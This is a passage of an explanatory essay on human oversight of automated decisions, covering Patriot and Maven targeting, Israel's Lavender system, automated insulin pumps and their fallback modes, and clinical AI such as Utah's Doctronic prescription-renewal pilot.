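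The Navy was less lenient after the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team had been unable to help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times (2025). The finding about his team makes the blame look less simple, because he depended on other people for the information behind his decision.

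The most drastic change in 2003 was that the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and crews in tests were still making errors like those of 2003.

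### Evidence on automation bias

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) names automation bias as a cause of both shootdowns. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. A general at the Army's air defence centre complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), after 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles, controllers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft.

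These explanations were made after the fact and cover only two events, so experiments are a useful check. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

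In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course that makes them comfortable with a system could be worse than no course. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained crews may behave differently.

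### Lavender and the Gospel

A Patriot crew has at most a minute to decide whether to fire. Decision-support systems that draw up target lists should give people more time, since many of the targets are buildings or people that an army could attack a day later. The best-known examples are Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), two Israeli systems used in Gaza.

The Israeli military acknowledges both tools. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines data and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to examine, and Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. IDF procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently, an authorised officer to approve the target and a commander to decide on the strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.

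Most of what the public has heard about how officers used Lavender comes from anonymous testimony. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify these claims without access to the systems.

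Some firmer evidence comes from a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch (2024) examined. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learned the characteristics of known suspects and then searched for other people who shared them. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests these characteristics might include being in a chat group with a suspect, or often changing phones or addresses, which civilians who flee their homes in a war also do.

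The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's reply to the *Guardian*, in which the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The presentation doesn't show how carefully officers checked the results. The IDF mostly describes its rules for checking, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers routinely approved targets in 20 seconds despite a rule requiring an independent examination, but the sources also dispute that the army enforced such a rule in the first weeks. Records of how long analysts spent on each suggestion, and how many they rejected, would settle much of the disagreement.

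Nobody seriously disputes that the software increased the number of targets. The Organization for World Peace quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, as saying that one system produced 100 new targets a day in a place where the military had sometimes found 50 a year. The military argues that better information also makes strikes more accurate. In a statement to *The Washington Post*, carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Each strike could have done less harm while the total harm rose because there were many more strikes.

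### Maven

The main American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sources, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons available to hit them. An operator can then order the strike in the same program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

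The public evidence for Maven's speed is much better than the evidence for its accuracy. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS takes this as a sign of productivity, which it is, but the comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on the system's performance in Iran.

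On the first day of that war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish that Maven chose the school. The strike made the value of human approval a political question. In September, witnesses told Congress that approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

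An older strike shows more clearly how a person can approve a mistake. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review.

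If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not show the commander who was in it. The detection led to an attack on men whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. Human approval is useful only if the person approving a strike has grounds for it beyond the detection.

Shabibi's companion article for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), examines Maven's early use in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm rose when AI came into use, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. This is a good reason to doubt official claims of greater precision, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

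### How long is a review?

The time available for each target depends on four numbers:

seconds per target = (reviewers on duty × 86,400 × share of their time spent reviewing) ÷ (targets per day × reviewers who must check each target)

The figure 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose a cell of 20 people works in two shifts, so ten are on duty at any time. Each person spends half their shift reviewing, and two people must check each target. With 1,000 targets a day, each reviewer has 216 seconds per target, or just over three and a half minutes. With 500 a day, the upper end of the pace Al-Monitor gives for the Iran campaign after three weeks, each has just over seven minutes.

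The cell of 20 comes from an exercise. The Iran campaign probably had more reviewers, and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, but the example still helps in judging the claim about 20 seconds. In December 2023, Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israel had struck more than 3,500 sites in about two weeks, or roughly 250 a day. At that rate, the same small cell could check each target twice, for more than 14 minutes each time. It would have to process 10,800 targets a day before its reviewers had only 20 seconds per check.

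So if Abraham's sources are right, the number of strikes did not make such short reviews necessary. Officers may also have had to review many names that never led to a strike, but an army with the money for thousands of bombs could have paid for more analysts. Someone decided how many people to assign and how much checking to require.

More time helps only if reviewers can use it to catch errors. In the Tornado's case, even a short delay would probably have been enough to correct the error. But a reviewer who spent fourteen minutes confirming that a target is male would not learn from that check that he is a civilian. A reviewer needs the original intelligence, some idea of what would count against the recommendation, and a commander who doesn't treat each rejection as lost output.

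### The commander's duty

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the law of war, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, even if he was not at the screen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and that he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes. He must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crimes, punish them or refer them to the proper authorities. The United States and Israel are not parties to the statute, but command responsibility is also part of customary law, which binds every state. The customary test of what a commander should have known is somewhat narrower.

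Parts of this transfer easily to a machine. A commander usually has more control over a weapon than over a soldier, and test reports or earlier accidents can show what he should have known. He can prevent harm by restricting the weapon or withdrawing it. He can't punish it, but he can report the failure and have engineers correct it, which serves much of the same purpose.

The main obstacle is that the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine commits no crimes because it has no intentions. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly, as they would if he ordered artillery fire on a town. War crimes generally require intent, though the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. A commander who honestly but carelessly trusted a bad system might not be guilty of any crime under international criminal law, but he could still face military discipline.

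Target lists are an easier case because they involve human subordinates. Suppose an officer approves 40 strikes without opening a single file, and his colonel knows. If those approvals are a crime, the colonel has the usual duty to stop and punish the officer. Software may make the colonel's knowledge easier to prove, since it can record how long each approval took. But if everyone sincerely believed the list, there may again be no crime for the colonel to answer for.

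### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more than a legal one. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. A machine that learns in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so nobody meets that condition.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. It seems unfair to blame the programmers, because they can't control the choices it makes for itself and may have warned that it could make bad ones. It also seems unfair to blame the commander, who couldn't control its actions either. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow believed that a war can be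 fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

The most convincing reply is that deploying an unpredictable weapon is itself a choice. A commander who releases one in a crowded city is responsible for taking the risk, even without knowing which civilians it will kill. Sparrow anticipated this reply and objected that it treats the weapon as an ordinary one that sometimes misses, which becomes less plausible the more the weapon decides for itself. But that objection applies at best to very advanced machines. People who use a list of suspects with a known 10 percent error rate can foresee that about one in ten names will be wrong.

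Another reply is that an army could prevent the gap by refusing to deploy a weapon until it can name someone who meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires understanding both the system and one's own responsibility for it. This would have been worth doing for the Patriot. Its software did not learn, and engineers could have explained every rule it applied. No one was held responsible for three deaths because many organisations had each contributed a little, which is probably a more common problem than the one Matthias described.

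Rebecca Crootof, one of the law professors who studied humans in the loop, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual is found guilty. Companies can similarly be liable for dangerous activities without being at fault. State liability would help victims more than the rare conviction of an officer, and it would give governments a financial reason to test their systems. But it would not deter individual commanders in the same way, and victims would still have to show that an attack was unlawful. As Barakat found, that is difficult when the military that carried out the attack holds most of the evidence.

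## Automated insulin delivery: when switching off is not safe

Holding fire would have saved the Tornado over Kuwait, but with many medical machines, doing nothing can also hurt the patient. People with type 1 diabetes wear automated insulin delivery systems day and night, and they can become seriously ill within hours if the system stops. Interrupting it safely requires a person or a simpler mode to take over the treatment, which an off switch doesn't provide.

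### How the loop works

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Patients have to supply the insulin themselves, in amounts that vary with food, exercise, illness and sleep. An automated system takes over much of this work in a cycle that typically repeats every five minutes:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose level and transmits it.
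2. An algorithm predicts where the level is heading, allowing for earlier insulin that has yet to take effect, and calculates a dose.
3. A pump delivers the dose under the skin, and later readings show its effect.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the algorithm as a separate medical device because it may control another company's pump. In most systems, called "hybrid", the wearer still enters meals because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. The wearer is therefore in the loop at mealtimes and on the loop the rest of the day.

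### Why stopping can injure

Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little causes glucose to rise, and the body starts burning fat and producing acids called ketones. If ketones build up, they cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* for the Omnipod 5 pump warns can be life-threatening without treatment.

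People who inject insulin usually take a long-acting kind that works for about a day. Pumps normally hold only rapid-acting insulin, so a few hours after a pump stops, its wearer has almost no insulin left. Stopping the pump is also a poor remedy for an overdose, because the insulin already under the skin keeps working and the wearer needs sugar to counter it.

Whether it is safe to switch off the pump therefore depends on the person's condition at the time, whereas an emergency stop on a factory press can usually just halt the machine. The pump should suspend insulin if glucose is falling towards a dangerous level, and the FDA's *Product Classification* database has a category for controllers that do this and then resume at set thresholds. If glucose is already high, suspending insulin makes things worse.

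### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. Wearers can also choose to turn automation off. The Omnipod 5, made by the American company Insulet, has a manual mode with the algorithm off, according to an FDA clearance document (2025). It also has a less drastic setting for exercise, called Activity, which reduces insulin and temporarily sets the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. A wearer who expects the algorithm to give too much insulin can therefore change its target without taking over all the dosing.

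Losing sensor data is a harder case because the wearer may be asleep. According to a regulatory summary for the Omnipod 5, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the system enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and delivers no more than the basal (background) rate already programmed into it. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

Suppose a wearer has a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour. Her glucose is high, so the algorithm is giving her 1.4 units an hour when the sensor fails.

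| Time | What happens | Insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Last valid reading | 1.4 units an hour |
| 2:20 | Limited mode begins | At most 0.8 units an hour |
| 3:20 | A valid reading arrives | Full automation resumes |

At the full preset rate, she receives 0.6 units less during that hour than she would have at the earlier rate. If one unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, her glucose ends up about 30 mg/dL higher as a result. That is undesirable but not an emergency, and she doesn't have to wake up. If the pump had stopped at 2:20 and she had slept until 7:00, she would have received no insulin for four hours and 40 minutes.

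The limited mode is only as safe as the preset rate. Patients and clinicians choose that rate in advance, much as a commander sets a weapon's limits before launch, and it may be wrong on a night when the patient is ill or has exercised hard. Without a sensor, the algorithm can't detect that the patient's glucose is falling.

Returning to automation has its own risks. An FDA recall record describes a defect in version 7.9 of the software for two Tandem Diabetes Care pumps. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in sensor data, the software filled in the trend incorrectly. It could then give too much or too little insulin, even though the sensor connection had come back.

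### What regulators require

In December 2019 the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first controller in a new category of device. The agency attached "special controls", conditions that later devices must meet to get the same easier route to market. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote these conditions into federal regulations. Manufacturers must show that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication between the devices fails and when it returns, which is where Tandem's later software went wrong. They must also test what happens if another fault, such as a blocked tube, occurs while communication is down.

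The rule requires clinical data, a training plan for users and healthcare providers, and a human-factors study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely. The controller must record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and whether anyone acknowledged the alarms. Investigators can then tell whether a patient ignored a warning or never received one.

Many of these conditions include the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA". This wording is as flexible as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive, but the FDA, an outside agency, decides what is appropriate, and the company that wants to sell the device can't waive the condition.

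The rule also addresses divided responsibility, which was a problem in the Patriot accidents. One company may make the sensor, another the pump and a third the algorithm. Before the controller goes on sale, its manufacturer must have a plan that assigns responsibility for handling complaints and for reporting and investigating injuries.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a wider group of machines, including ventilators and anaesthesia systems that adjust themselves to the patient. Manufacturers may depart from this guidance if they still meet the underlying law. Its section on fallback modes is in effect a specification for handing control safely to the user. It advises designers to consider how long users take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. A device that leaves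 automatic mode should display why it did so, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem.

The device also needs information from the user, so before automation resumes, it should prompt them to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Without a record of a syringe injection, the insulin algorithm may treat the same high reading a second time.

The guidance also warns that a closed-loop machine can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. If the machine keeps raising a drug dose to stop a patient's blood pressure from falling, the pressure stays normal and the monitor's alarm never sounds. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would notice that the patient needed more and more of it. Designers should therefore display the dose as well as the result, and warn users when the machine is close to its limit.

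For technical detail, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing this type of controller, whose current consolidated version is IEC (2020). Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, says it applies to many types of controller, including adaptive ones and neural networks. The standard has clauses on usability, alarms, data logging and fallback modes. It governs how engineers specify and test a controller, so it can't determine which fallback is safest for a particular patient.

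The FDA's most demanding recommendation is that manufacturers whose instructions rely on a user to notice an unsafe condition and step in should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Simulations may not be enough, because some errors appear only in real use. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience automation bias and failed alarms during practice, preparation that Patriot crews did not have.

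### The patient as supervisor

An anaesthetist can watch the machine in an operating theatre, but at home the person supervising an insulin system is usually the patient, or a parent if the patient is a young child. Tandem's t:slim X2 pump, for example, is for people aged two and over.

Wearers have considerable work to do. In *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology*, Tandem Diabetes Care tells them to confirm that the tubing is delivering insulin and to respond quickly to problems. After an earlier fault in a Tandem phone app, the FDA advised people to charge their pumps before going to sleep and always carry backup supplies. The backup supplies matter most, because a patient with a dead pump and no other insulin has the authority to take over but no means of doing so.

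This arrangement solves some problems that are very hard to solve in war. The person supervising the system is also the person it affects, so she has a strong reason to pay attention, and she knows things the sensor can't detect, such as that she is about to go for a run. Unlike the people a missile hits, an adult patient has also consented to the treatment and can withdraw.

But a patient who consents to a treatment does not thereby accept every defect in it, and she can't supervise a fault she can't detect. She may also become a moral crumple zone. If a pump stops because of a false alarm and she sleeps through it, others could blame her injury on her failure to respond, although the pump caused the emergency.

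### Would more human control be better?

Trial evidence favours automation for routine dosing. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) reports a trial of Control-IQ with 168 people aged 14 and over. The comparison group also had a pump and a sensor, but no controller. The automated group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the other group stayed at 59 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, and nobody in the other group did.

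A later trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022), tested a device that gives its wearer much less control. It followed 326 people for 13 weeks. Wearers entered their weight at the start and indicated whether each meal was about their usual size, larger or smaller. They couldn't adjust the doses themselves. Their average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent, while it stayed at 7.7 percent in people who continued their usual care. Severe hypoglycaemia was somewhat more frequent with the device, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

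These results are strong evidence against requiring a patient to approve every dose. She would have to make hundreds of decisions a day, and would probably make many of them less well than the algorithm does. The trials provide much less evidence about rare hardware faults, which a few hundred people may not encounter in a few months. The patient has to take over in those cases, and she depends on alarms to know when.

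### When the alarm is the fault

On 25 November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

Stopping for a real blockage makes sense because insulin can build up behind it and then enter the body all at once. In a false alarm, stopping withholds insulin that would have got through. The Omnipod's response to a lost sensor works while the wearer sleeps, but this precaution depends entirely on her waking up, possibly repeatedly.

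Two other faults involved the parts that alert the wearer. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi explains that software could wrongly detect a failure in the motor that makes the pump vibrate. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. In the t:slim X2, faulty speaker wiring could also stop insulin delivery, and another FDA *Insulin Pump Correction* reports 59 injuries.

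If a pump can't sound an alarm but can still deliver insulin, running it at a preset rate while a separate device sends warnings might often be safer than stopping it. Stopping it prevents an overdose that the wearer might not learn of, but going without insulin is also dangerous, and she may have lost her glucose readings just when she needs them. For the t:slim, the FDA notice recommended using the sensor manufacturer's app as a second source of alarms.

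Independent readings matter even more when no alarm sounds. In the 2026 Omnipod 5 recall, a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the device. The algorithm might respond to rising glucose by increasing the dose, but some of the extra insulin would leak too. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April. A second FDA *Insulin Pump Recall*, for leaks nearer the skin, listed 24 more serious injuries and told patients not to rely only on the pump's alerts. The leaks didn't affect the glucose sensors, so a patient could still see that insulin wasn't lowering her glucose.

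A more sensitive alarm might catch more leaks, but it would also go off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a pump has one blockage every 60 days and detects all of them, but also gives a false alarm every ten days. Only one alarm in seven is real. The wearer could reasonably come to expect a false alarm each time, even though ignoring a real one might put her in hospital.

People who hear too many unnecessary alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The best evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, about 89 percent were false. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time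 in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses' responses and found that they were slower when a patient's monitor had produced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

The second study was observational, so other differences between patients may explain part of the delay. A pump wearer also differs from a nurse because every alarm concerns her own body. But she has no colleague to take the next shift, and many of her alarms come at night. Each false alarm makes the next handover less reliable, so a manufacturer that relies on wearers to respond should have to show that they will still do so after months of false alarms.

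## Medical AI that advises or prescribes: what a clinician's signature requires

When an insulin pump fails, the patient has to take over her own treatment. By contrast, the law requires a licensed professional to authorise most prescriptions, and that professional's signature shows who made the decision. AI now produces some of the recommendations that clinicians sign. Utah has agreed to let software renew prescriptions, eventually with no doctor checking them first.

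### Supervision before AI

A medical licence is a state's permission to practise, and a licensing board can act against a doctor who misuses it. Scope of practice means what the law allows each profession to do. Nurse practitioners, for example, can prescribe independently in some US states but need a doctor's involvement in others. Within that scope, clinicians must meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances, so a reasonable decision that turns out badly doesn't breach it.

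Informed consent requires the clinician to explain the proposed treatment, its main risks and the alternatives, and allows the patient to refuse. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. Employers are usually also liable for their employees' negligence.

Doctors in training become independent gradually, one task at a time. A resident may be ready to adjust a blood pressure drug alone but not to perform a lumbar puncture, and the supervising doctor remains responsible for both. The body that accredits American residency programmes distinguishes three levels of supervision: direct, in which the supervising doctor is present or watching remotely; indirect, in which she is available to step in; and oversight, in which she reviews the work afterwards.

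Several plans for medical AI copy this approach, but a resident usually makes a mistake with one patient at a time, while software repeats it with every patient who fits the pattern. An update can also change the software's behaviour overnight, so a good record may come from a version no longer in use.

### Advice that a clinician can check

The simplest arrangement is for software to advise and a clinician to decide. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

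- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and ask for evidence that it works. For software that passes, the clinician's ability to check the advice takes the place of the FDA's review.

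The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains what independent review involves. Developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to build it and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also see which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the standard for independent review because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations, which was also the Patriot crews' problem.

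Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. In the 2026 revision, the FDA says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change is sensible, since adding bad options to a list doesn't make anyone safer. But a doctor who sees one answer has less reason to think of another, and someone has to decide that only one answer is appropriate before the doctor sees it.

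The test's main weakness is that it concerns only whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review the basis of its advice. No one has to show that clinicians actually do this, or that they catch errors when they do.

Experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they judged the causes correctly 73 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model's predictions, and by 4.4 when the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its prediction. With deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level.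 Highlighting should have exposed the bias, but accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level with it, and the difference between the two results could have been due to chance.

The participants had no patient to examine and nothing at stake. Highlighted X-rays are also a crude kind of explanation, and a written argument that cites a guideline may be easier to check. Software that analyses images doesn't qualify for the exemption. Still, the study is direct evidence against assuming that clinicians will notice when an explanation they are shown is bad.

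Experienced clinicians are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists were right in 82 percent of cases and the least experienced in 80 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46 and 20 percent.

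### A file prepared for signature

AI can also do most of the work on a case before a doctor sees it. *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) describes Google's test of this arrangement with a version of AMIE, its conversational system for medical diagnosis. AMIE interviewed the patient by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor then reviewed the file, edited it if necessary and decided what to send.

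The researchers used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. They compared AMIE with two groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care doctors, all under the same rule against giving advice. Independent assessors rated AMIE's interviews and summaries more highly than the clinicians', and the final decisions were better when supervising doctors worked from AMIE's files. Reviewing a file also took less time than a full consultation did in earlier research.

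This is good evidence that one doctor could safely supervise more consultations, but it doesn't show that AMIE is a better clinician than the people it was compared with. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, which probably made them look less able than they are. Doctors normally advise patients as they talk to them, and what a patient says in response can change the diagnosis.

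Signing later also means the doctor mostly knows only what the AI asked about. If it never asks a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the file may look reassuring. The doctor can catch a bad conclusion by reading the file, but she has to think of a missing question herself. Reading the transcript or phoning the patient would help, but would use up some of the time saved.

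### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah's pilot, in which a chatbot renews existing prescriptions, goes further. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, the chatbot's maker, and the service started in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

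Doctronic can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of about 190 drugs it could renew included vitamin D, antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Flecainide can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, so it was a strange choice for routine renewal.

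A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests she was due. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the software must refer her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal to a doctor.

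Under the original terms, doctors' involvement falls in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase two. This is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence of how well the AI would handle blood thinners.

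But 250 renewals are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the first 250 would have a 78 percent chance of containing none. In phase three, the software would make about ten such mistakes over 10,000 renewals, and a 10 percent sample would include one of them on average. The state would mostly depend on pharmacists, patients and the software's own warnings to find the others.

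#### The objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A patient taking lisinopril for blood pressure, for instance, may feel well while her potassium rises to a dangerous level, which only a blood test would show.

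State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board's doctors advise on medical licensing but can't end the agreement, which the AI office can do at any time and for any reason.

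In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026) had written in June to urge the board to press for continued physician oversight. Since then, the board has set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, so doctors now have more influence than at the launch.

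Doctronic's best argument is that the existing system is less careful than the board implied in its letter. In its proposal, the company observed that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. People also go without medicine while they wait for an appointment, and stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. The fair comparison is therefore with how busy clinics actually handle refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined one part of that comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, in light of the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The state later told the board that it had improved the requirements on records and continuity of care.

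#### Results so far

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

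The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and it could not catch a careless approval. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its software had gathered. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

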